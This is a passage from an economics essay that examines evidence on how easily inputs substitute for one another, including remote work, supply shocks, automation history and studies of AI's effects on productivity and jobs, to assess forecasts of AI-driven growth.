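The 2021 paper by Eberly and colleagues uses the added cost of masks, distancing and cleaning in British workplaces, which a survey of firms measured in each of 13 industries. If σ is 2 and these costs rise by 5 percentage points more in one industry than in another, the ratio of home workers to workplace workers should rise by about 10 percent more there. Because the design compares industries with each other, the effect of the national stimulus cancels out.

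The elasticity estimates range from 1.14 to 3.27. The lowest estimate uses all the data and is not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level. Excluding hotels and restaurants, where firms responded to higher costs by furloughing people, raises it to 1.95. The abstract of the 2021 paper highlights an elasticity above 1, but the abstract of the 2026 version doesn't mention one.

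In *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences*, Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2020) avoided the problems of pandemic data by using data from before the pandemic. They noticed that about 40 percent of workers sometimes worked from home but only about 5 percent mainly did. If a day at home were a perfect substitute for a day in the office, most people would choose whichever was better and do it every day.

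To estimate σ, they built a model in which people in occupations suited to remote work choose where to live and how to divide their working days between home and office. People in outer suburbs commuted for about 48 minutes each way, compared with 26 for those closer in, so office days took more of their time. How much more often they worked from home indicates how easily home and office days substitute for each other. The 2023 draft estimates σ at 3.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.002 to 6.105. A 2021 presentation of the same work estimated it at about 5.

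With that interval in Barnett's formula, a thousandfold rise in remote work would multiply output by about 11 to about 280. At face value, even the low end supports his tenfold forecast, but the interval measures a different kind of substitution. Davis and colleagues measured how easily a person can swap a day at home for a day at the office when doing the same job, whereas Barnett needs to know whether more legal research or software can make up for a shortage of plumbers. An analyst who works equally well in either place is evidence of a high σ between locations, but not between kinds of work.

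Their model also offers a different explanation for why output held up. They calculate that, to account for an expected fourfold rise in days worked from home after the pandemic, the productivity of home work relative to office work must have risen by 48 percent for less educated workers and 82 percent for college graduates. They attribute much of this increase to people learning to use the technology once everyone had adopted it. If home work improved that much during the pandemic, a method that holds the technology fixed would overstate how easily home work substitutes for office work.

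The formula also assumes that σ stays constant as remote work grows. A small example shows how far it could fall.

In a hypothetical economy, 300 workers all earn the same. Accounting firms employ 100 of them, 72 remotely and 28 in person. Builders employ the other 200, 30 remotely and 170 in person. Overall, 34 percent of workers work remotely, as in Barnett's data. Neither industry can replace remote workers with in-person workers or the reverse, so every 72 remote accountants need 28 colleagues on site. But customers switch very easily between the two industries' products, with an elasticity of substitution of 31.

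If remote workers become more plentiful, accounting becomes cheaper relative to construction. Customers buy more accounting, and in-person workers move from building sites to accounting firms, where each supports more remote workers. The economy absorbs the extra remote work with little fall in its price, and σ measured for the whole economy would be about 10.

This can continue only until all 198 in-person workers are in accounting, where they can support 509 remote workers (198 × 72/28), about five times the original 102. Any further remote workers have nobody on site to work with, so σ is effectively zero. The table compares this economy with Barnett's formula, which keeps σ at 10 throughout.

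| Increase in remote work | Output with σ fixed at 10 | Output with two industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 times | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| 100 times | 31 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 times | 303 | 2.27 |

The two economies are almost identical until remote work has risen fivefold, and then they differ by a factor of more than 100, so no one could distinguish them using data from a doubling of remote work.

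The example is deliberately extreme, since nobody would accept tax returns in place of a house. It shows only that σ can be high today even if the limit on output is low. That limit depends heavily on how much in-person work the most remote industry still needs. Suppose accounting firms needed only 1 person on site for every 99 remote workers, builders employed 3 remote workers and 197 in person, and customers' willingness to switch were again set so that σ started at 10. Output would then level off at about 59 times its starting level, well above Barnett's tenfold.

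Companies might get close to that ratio over a decade of reorganizing, and better robots, which Barnett's forecast leaves out, would take over some of the in-person work. The first months of the pandemic couldn't show how far this would go, because companies had little time to redesign the work that remained on-site.

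## When one input is scarce: supply cut-offs and the evidence on bottlenecks

Economists learned little about bottlenecks from the pandemic, because office workers kept doing most of their work from home. They can learn more from an event that removes one input and leaves the others in place, because the further output falls, the lower σ must be. Two events come close to this. In 2011 an earthquake cut American factories off from Japanese parts, and in 2022 Russia stopped sending gas to Germany.

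### Japanese parts after the Tōhoku earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of March 11, 2011 left almost 20,000 people dead or missing in northeast Japan and caused power cuts that lasted for months. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within a month. Container ships take weeks to cross the Pacific, so American imports from Japan did not fall until April.

Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied how the shortage affected American factories. They linked customs records to ownership data to identify the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies. These subsidiaries bought about 22 percent of their inputs, by cost, from Japan, compared with 1 percent for other firms. The paper compared them with other multinationals, weighted to resemble the subsidiaries in size and industry.

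No monthly records of each firm's output exist, so Boehm and colleagues used its exports to Canada and Mexico as a proxy. By May the Japanese subsidiaries' exports were 53 percent below trend relative to the comparison group, and their imports of parts and materials had fallen roughly in proportion. To check the proxy, the researchers looked at carmakers, which do publish monthly production figures. Output at Japanese-owned car plants in North America was almost 60 percent below trend in May and took until September to recover.

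Imported inputs made up about 35 percent of the subsidiaries' costs. Halving an input with that share would cut output by 22 percent if the elasticity of substitution (σ) were 1, and by 37 percent if it were 0.2. Output would fall by half only if σ were 0.

This reasoning holds only if the plants kept their other inputs. A company that could instantly lay off workers and cancel orders would shrink in line with its parts supply, regardless of σ. Boehm and colleagues found that the subsidiaries did not cut their American workforce significantly, so the plants had workers but not enough parts.

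They also estimated σ directly. For the Japanese subsidiaries, it was 0.2 between Japanese and other materials, and 0.03 between materials and the combination of workers and machines. For other firms that bought from Japan, σ between materials was 0.4 to 0.6. One likely reason for the difference is that the subsidiaries bought mostly from their parent companies, and often bought specialized parts that nobody else made.

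The country lost much less than these firms did. American manufacturing output fell by roughly 1 percent, and output of durable goods by almost 2 percent. A driver who couldn't get a new Toyota could buy a Ford, or wait. Because buyers can adjust in these ways, an economy can have a higher σ than any of its factories. Switching between brands may also have widened the measured gap between Japanese subsidiaries and their rivals.

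### Germany without Russian gas

Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia before the invasion of Ukraine. On March 7, 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion began, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast what would happen if the supply stopped. It assumed that other countries could replace little of the Russian gas within a year. Power stations could switch to coal or nuclear energy, but everyone else would have to manage with about 30 percent less gas.

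As a precaution, they set σ between gas and other inputs at 0.1, below the published estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for households and up to 0.5 for industrial heating. This gave a loss of 2.2 percent of GDP. A more detailed model, which let industries and importers adjust to one another, gave a loss of 0.2 to 0.3 percent of national spending. Their published range for the loss was 0.5 to 3 percent.

Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on the mathematical models behind the forecast, and studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. The German government kept buying the gas. Russia then cut deliveries through the main pipeline in June and stopped them at the end of August.

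Two of the forecasters revisited the question in Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), *The Power of Substitution*. Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany used about 20 percent less gas than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent. GDP grew by almost 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Chemical and glass makers reduced production by up to 20 percent, but industrial output as a whole fell only slightly. Critics had expected these production cuts to force the firms' customers to shut down, but the customers often bought the same products from abroad.

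This evidence rules out σ of zero, which would have meant 20 percent less output from 20 percent less gas. It cannot distinguish a 1 percent loss of output from a 3 percent loss, because nobody can observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas. Moll and colleagues point out that a 12 percent loss would imply that the economy would otherwise have grown by about 12 percent, which is absurd. They were judging their own predictions, but the economist Tarek Hassan agreed that events had borne them out. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (2023), Hassan added that such predictions assume governments let prices and incentives work.

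Germany could also import gas from elsewhere, as well as chemicals made with gas in other countries. If AI leaves human labor as the scarce input everywhere at once, no country will be able to make up the shortage with imports.

### When a small cost share misleads

The damage from losing gas depends partly on how easily other inputs can replace it (σ), which two arguments made before the cut-off left out. Many people reasoned that losing some gas could not matter much because gas was a small part of the economy. Others reasoned that losing it would be a disaster because factories cannot run without it.

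Economists often estimate the effect of a shortage by multiplying the input's share of total costs by the percentage lost. David Baqaee, one of the German forecasters, and Emmanuel Farhi showed that this rule works for small shocks but can fail badly for large ones, because the price of a scarce input rises and changes its share of costs.

Moll and colleagues calculate that a 20 percent cut in gas would lower output by 2.7 percent if σ were 0.05. If gas is 1 percent of costs, the formula from the first section gives the same loss, whereas the cost-share rule gives a loss of only 0.2 percent. The table shows the results for other cuts.

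| Cut in gas | Cost-share rule | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | 1 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.3 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.7 percent | 2.7 percent | 20 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.3 percent | 2.3 percent | 11 percent | 30 percent |

For a 1 percent cut, the rule is accurate unless firms cannot substitute for the scarce input at all. For a 30 percent cut when σ is 0.05, it understates the loss by a factor of nearly 40.

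The formula also gives the share of income that would go to gas after the cut. With σ at 0.05, a 20 percent cut would raise that share from 1 percent to 41 percent. With σ at 0.1, it would rise to 7 percent. Bachmann and colleagues suggest using this as a check, because it is easier to judge how much a country might pay for energy than to judge σ.

The same arithmetic applies when other inputs become abundant. Cutting gas by 20 percent changes the ratio of gas to other inputs as much as raising all the others by 25 percent. Suppose AI made every other input unlimited while the gas supply stayed fixed. If σ remained at 0.05, output could rise by at most 27 percent, even though gas is only 1 percent of costs today. If σ were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold. An input such as electricity or the chips used in AI research could therefore become a bottleneck even if it is a small share of costs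 today.

### How much time firms have

Substitution usually gets easier with time. In the first weeks of a shortage, a factory can do little more than run down its stocks. Over a year it can find another supplier or redesign a product, and over twenty years it can replace its machinery. Bachmann and colleagues therefore expected σ to start low and rise over the medium and long run. Boehm and colleagues warn that any estimate applies to a particular time horizon and kind of shock.

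Time alone does not explain the differences between these cases. Japanese subsidiaries and other American firms had the same six months to respond to the earthquake, but the other firms substituted between materials more easily. Gas from Norway can replace gas from Russia, whereas a transmission built for one car rarely fits another.

In the German debate, opponents of an embargo argued that the country needed the extra months of Russian gas to fill its storage. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany would have had enough without them. If Russian gas had stopped in March 2022, storage would still have been about 25 percent full at the end of the following winter, compared with the actual level of about 65 percent. This assumes that people would have used the same amount of gas either way.

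Companies adopting AI will have years to adjust, so the σ estimated from a six-month parts shortage is probably too low for a forecast covering decades. But if AI multiplied the output of some kinds of work within months, firms would have as little time to reorganize as the car plants did, and the lower σ would apply.

### Past automation and its weak links

Supply cut-offs last months, whereas Jones and Tonetti try to measure bottlenecks over seventy years. In their model, production requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to machines or people, whichever costs less. Machines can replace people completely within a task, but one task is a poor substitute for another. In this model, σ therefore measures substitution between tasks, and they set it at 0.3 in the March 2026 draft.

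Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are mostly below one, and a review of many studies put the average at 0.3. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, should be lower than these estimates, because they include firms' ability to hand more tasks to machines.

Their other reason is that the share of American business income paid for computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that its share rose.

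The second argument is weaker than it looks. Computers' share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, while computing power was growing very rapidly. This is consistent with the model, in which giving computers new tasks raises their share and making them better at old tasks lowers it. The share therefore depends on both σ and the speed of automation, and one national series cannot separate their effects.

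The choice of σ matters enormously. Jones and Tonetti derive a simple formula for what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes:

Output after ÷ output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' share of GDP today. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labor at about a third. The table shows the percentage gain in GDP.

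| Share of GDP automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (software) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2 | 6 |
| One third (cognitive labor) | 11 | 19 | 50 | 238 |
| One half | 19 | 35 | 100 | 700 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which automating half of all inputs raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result when σ is 0.2, the value used in a later draft of the paper, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). With σ at 0.5, the same automation would double GDP. The formula does not apply to Barnett's preferred σ of 10, for remote and in-person work, because the gain becomes infinite once σ reaches 1.

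### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into two parts. One is a baseline that includes people getting better at their tasks. The other is the extra speed at which machines improve, multiplied by the share of income that goes to machines. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, in percent per year, this gives

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and almost all productivity growth came from using them.

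They then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but existing machines had kept improving at the same pace. Those machines would have become so productive that their output became cheap. Their share of income would have fallen from 35 percent to almost nothing, and further improvements would hardly have mattered. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would not have happened. On this account, growth came from continually giving machines new tasks, as factories did when they extended electric motors from the main shaft to each machine.

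The 87 percent figure falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5. A figure above 100 percent means that productivity would have declined. The exercise also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as fast without new uses to sell them for, which is unlikely.

### Asking ChatGPT about the past

The greatest weakness is the measure of how quickly firms automated, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in selected years. On average, its answers put the automated share of private business tasks at about a third in 1950 and about 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, firms automated 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

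The baseline in the growth calculation depends directly on that number:

baseline = 2.3 − 1.43 × automation rate

The 2.3 is the growth of output per unit of labor, adjusted for labor's share of income, and 1.43 is 1/(1 − σ). An automation rate of 1.7 gives a baseline of −0.1. If the true rate were half as high, the baseline would be 1.1, almost all of the 1.2 percent growth, and the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report this test, and in the January draft they call the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

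A language model can summarize what historians wrote about spot-welding, but it has no reliable source for what fraction of "management of the factory" was automatic in 1967. It may also produce smooth trends because those sound plausible. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the queries many times to get margins of error, but this would only show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are. Checking their accuracy would require independent evidence, such as hand-coded records for a few industries.

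### Two simulated futures

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

In the first scenario, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. Annual growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. The equations then give infinite income around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though this is not a literal prediction.

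The estimates are still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones put growth in 2040 at 13 percent in the fast case. That case starts in 2020 with growth of more than 4 percent, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are already too early.

The futures differ because of Φ, a measure of feedback. If Φ is above 1, each round of growth produces a larger one and growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. Jones and Tonetti get a Φ of 2.06 for the fast case and 0.95 for the slow one. With population growing 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, although the economy takes well over a century to get near that rate.

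They also give an approximation that ties Φ to the data:

Φ ≈ (0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate)/3

Halving ChatGPT's automation rate in this formula gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3 percent, which is slower than today. The slow acceleration in their main scenario is therefore as uncertain as the measure of past automation. The timing of that acceleration is also poor evidence about the end point, because in the slow case the path looks the same for 75 years with or without full automation.

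Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It mainly disagrees about robots, which it expects to match people at general physical work around 2030. After that, it argues, σ between human tasks and the rest will hardly matter, because the remaining weak links will be things like energy. It also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have affected them much.

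As the blog argues, no estimate from those years could detect a sudden break in the speed of automation. But its case for the break rests on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks, which it extends to physical tasks. σ would also still matter for the new bottlenecks, as the gas example shows.

### How Britain escaped the limits of land

Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input. It grew food for people, fodder for horses, and wood for fuel and building. When the population rose, each worker had less land, and wages fell.

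Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson (2025) estimated a model of this economy using centuries of English data on wages, population, land rents and capital. Until about 1600, wages rose only when the population fell, as after a plague, which implies no productivity growth. Productivity then grew for two centuries before output took off around 1800. Over the next 60 years, wages rose more than in the previous 200.

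They attribute much of that acceleration to the economy's falling dependence on land rather than to faster productivity growth. The strongest evidence is land rents. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher, but rents stayed nearly flat. The likely reason is coal. A mine takes up far less land than the forest needed to supply the same heat, and steam engines used that heat to do work previously done by horses, which needed land for their oats and hay.

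Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke (2020) compared European cities and found that those near coalfields grew faster, but only after 1750, when the technology to use the coal was spreading. Coalfields formed long before anyone built a city, so their location is unrelated to most other causes of growth, although coal districts may have had other advantages, such as nearby iron ore.

An economist in 1700 who estimated σ between land and other inputs from the previous four centuries would have found a severe bottleneck and probably forecast slow growth indefinitely. Bouscasse and colleagues' results give reason not to treat σ as permanent, because a new technology can change which inputs an economy needs. They are weaker evidence about speed, since Britain had two centuries of rising productivity before growth took off, and the estimates come from one country and depend on the model's assumptions.

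Labor may also be harder to replace than land, because it is used for a far wider range of tasks. If AI were beginning to reduce the economy's dependence on labor, workers' share of income should fall, as land's share did. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, workers' share fell from about 67 percent of American private business income in 2000 to 58 percent in 2023, but it has not fallen much during the 2020s.

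## Natural experiments on AI itself

Evidence from past technologies can mislead forecasters about which workers AI will affect. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) compares patents with descriptions of American occupations over nearly two centuries to measure how closely new inventions matched each occupation's tasks. Throughout the twentieth century, technology moved employment toward occupations that required more education and paid more. The paper's model predicts that AI will do the opposite, assuming it mostly automates cognitive tasks that require little experience.

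The pattern by age may also reverse with AI. In the historical data, employment fell more steeply with exposure among older workers than younger ones, much as experienced telephone operators fared worse than young women starting out. The first signs of harm from AI are among young workers.

Studies of AI itself examine the relevant technology, but most are weaker natural experiments than the study of telephone exchanges because ChatGPT reached most of the world at once.

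### When access is cut off

Losing access to AI resembles Germany's loss of Russian gas on a smaller scale. Italy was an early case. Its privacy regulator announced a ban on ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, and the ban began the next day.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared how often users in Italy released finished software, hour by hour, with how often users did so in countries such as France and Austria, where ChatGPT was still available. The groups did not differ on the day the ban was announced or over the following weekend. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that one reason may be that weekend programmers were mostly at home, where they could more easily get around the ban with software that hid their location.

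*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) finds evidence suggesting that Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban lowered productivity. *Beyond Code* (2025) finds no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, but it does find that developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). The ban was a weak test because, as *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes, Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. The comparison therefore measures the effect of losing one 2023 chatbot on people who had other options.

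Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected records of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and looked for their effects on automated cryptocurrency trading by 8,997 operators. Ethereum publicly records the release of new trading programs and the trades that existing programs make, so Wu could separate the effects on writing software from the effects on running it. When Anthropic's or OpenAI's services failed for eight hours, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell by 33 percent that day and by 34 percent two days later. Programs already in use kept making the most common kinds of trade at their normal rate. The same operators released other kinds of software about as often as usual, which suggests that the drop did not come from a general decline in their activity.

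Releases were above normal on the third day after the outage, but not statistically significantly so. Over all four days, releases averaged 15 percent below normal, for a total loss of about 60 percent of one normal day's releases. That estimate is barely significant, and its margin of error includes zero under one of the two methods Wu uses to calculate it. Wu also can't see which operators use AI or whether they switched to another provider during an outage.

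Even a precise estimate of an outage's effect would not tell us how much AI adds to output. People may wait for a service to return when they would have replaced one that was gone for good, which makes AI look more essential than it is. Workers may also keep what AI has taught them, which has the opposite effect. Wu cites a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond that customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

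### When access arrives in stages

*Generative AI at Work* (2025) studies a software company that began giving its customer support staff an AI assistant in late 2020. The assistant ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and suggested replies during customer chats. Staff received it at different times, so those still waiting served as the comparison group. Among 5,172 workers, access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, and less experienced workers gained the most.

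del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed the evidence on productivity by type of study. Gains were 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and generally lower in natural experiments. They attribute the lower figures to the difficulty of fitting AI into real workplaces. The choice of tasks probably matters too, because more than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined ones.

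The newest rollout study covers much more capable tools. In early 2026 many Microsoft engineers began using Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that write and run code with limited supervision. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5. They estimated what these engineers would have produced without the tools, using the output of engineers who never adopted them and 15 months of earlier data on both groups. Over the next four months, adopters merged 24 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes that a team accepts) than estimated (uncertainty range 15 to 34 percent). The gain was 29 percent in February and 20 percent in March and April, a difference that could be chance.

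Engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so this comparison is weaker than the customer-support one. A large project starting in January might lead someone both to try a new tool and to merge more code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect. That makes a lasting difference between the groups less likely, but it doesn't rule out an effect from projects that began in January. They acknowledge that merged pull requests are not the same as value. All three work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they found about twice as large a gain for Copilot CLI as for Claude Code.

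Shortly after the study's data end on April 29, Microsoft announced that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licenses and should move to Copilot CLI. This could have been a better experiment because the engineers had no say in the change. It could show which tool is more useful, but not how much either adds compared with having none.

### Comparing occupations after ChatGPT

Because ChatGPT became available almost everywhere in November 2022, many researchers compare occupations by their exposure to AI instead of comparing places. Freelance marketplaces showed large effects early. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 percent on these sites, while demand for AI-related work grew. A client can stop hiring a freelance translator without reorganizing anything, so these markets may respond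 sooner than companies. Like the studies of Chinese imports, though, studies of these markets measure relative effects, and they don't show how much work freelancers found elsewhere.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later, is the most widely discussed study of employees. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, through June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and divides them into five groups.

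Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline result is that young workers' employment in the exposed groups fell 19 percent relative to the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent. It grew because firms hired fewer young people, not because they laid more off.

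Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, which makes them a useful second comparison group. If demand for an exposed occupation had fallen for some unrelated reason, older workers should have suffered too. But a general slowdown in hiring would mostly hurt people looking for a first job, so the age pattern alone doesn't identify AI as the cause.

Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give its Claude models and whether they delegate the work or do it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly delegated, but was flat or rising in those where people worked with the model. They consider this their most direct evidence about how AI might be responsible for the decline, but they call all their results descriptive, not causal.

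### Denmark's workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, have data on who uses AI, which the American researchers lack. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and teachers. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours through December 2024.

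A paper earlier titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found that workers who used chatbots fared no differently from similar workers who didn't. Its estimates rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large time savings.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't, even when the employer also provided training and its own chatbot. If AI caused the decline, it should have been larger where firms were using AI.

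Chatbots changed the work itself. About 17 percent of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI programs had taken on new tasks because of AI, such as checking its output, compared with 8 percent at workplaces without them. Eighty-five percent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks. Chatbot users were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few people switched to affect average earnings.

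### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from timing, because the Danish data stop at the end of 2024. In the American payroll data, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 percentage points in 2024 and 20 points by mid-2026, so about a third of the gap appeared after the Danish data ended.

The Danish method could also miss real effects. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later, or because a rival that uses AI has taken its customers. Either way, AI would have reduced employment at a firm that had not adopted it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both concerns, and also note that firms choose whether to adopt AI. They can't run the Danish test because ADP removes the names of firms. They found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by 19 percent, in the states where people used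 Claude the most, but those states may differ in many other ways.

Interest rates are the most common alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied that rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. In the August revision, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers at 18 percentage points. Occupations that are most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. But the sensitivity measure uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rates affected office work in 2022.

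Critics also point out, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, that exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, and had lost that gain by November 2022. They have since lost another 17 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if this were only the end of a pandemic boom, the decline would have stopped once it had erased the early gain.

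That is a good argument against a temporary boom as the cause, but not against a longer-lasting one. The relative decline averaged about 5 points a year both from the peak in mid-2020 to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and from then until June 2026.

Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation changes the results most. It cuts the 18-point decline to 9 points, and in a second sample it cuts a 19-point decline to 6, which is not statistically significant. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could have hurt young graduates. The adjustment could also remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the formal knowledge that colleges teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range.

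The choice of exposure score matters less. Under each of five other scores, young workers' employment falls by 10 to 13 percent in the most exposed occupations. But the scores mostly rank similar office jobs near the top, so their agreement doesn't show that AI is the cause. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that a job's suitability for remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted lower junior hiring in the payroll data.

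Studies of all workers can easily miss a decline that affects only the young. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the most exposed occupations in 2022. A 19 percent shortfall among young workers in those occupations is about 1 percent of total employment. This is compatible with studies that find little overall change, such as the research on the mix of American occupations summarized in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

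Payroll and survey data also produce different estimates. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP payroll data but only 2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points, but differ for education, health care and public administration. Recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference.

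ADP's clients are also larger than average, and the main sample includes only firms that remained clients throughout. Young people might be finding jobs at new, small companies that the sample leaves out. The 19 percent figure is therefore better evidence about office jobs at large firms than about the whole country.

### A treatment that keeps improving

AI companies replace their models every few months, which causes problems that most of the historical studies did not have. A dial telephone installed in 1924, for example, worked much like one installed in 1934.

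The first is delay. The table shows how old the evidence was when the latest version of each study appeared.

| Study | AI system | Data end | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Assistant from the GPT-3 family | 2021 | 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Chatbots | December 2024 | March 2026 |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Claude Code and Copilot CLI | April 2026 | July 2026 |
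| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | All generative AI | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Wu | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic services | October 2026 | November 2026 |

The most convincing comparison, in customer support, is also the oldest. Researchers are now producing results faster, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they will update their main results every month. But even a current estimate covers only the models people have used so far, and forecasters need to know the effects of future models.

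Improvement in AI models can also distort the estimate. Suppose Team A gets access to AI in 2024 and Team B in 2025, and both always use the latest model, which raises output by 10 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Team B | 100 | 100 | 120 |

Comparing the teams in 2024 gives the correct effect of 10. In 2025, Team B's output rises by 20, but Team A's also rises by 10 because its AI model improved. A researcher who uses Team A as the comparison group subtracts that 10 and concludes that AI raised Team B's output by 10, half the true effect. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only with teams that don't have AI yet, but eventually every team has it.

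A growing effect is also hard to interpret. The shortfall among young American workers widened from 15 to 19 percent in about a year. If AI is the cause, the shortfall could have grown because models improved or because more firms adopted the same models. The two explanations imply different forecasts, because adoption levels off once most firms have the technology, while improving models could keep widening the shortfall.

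### Comparison groups that also use AI

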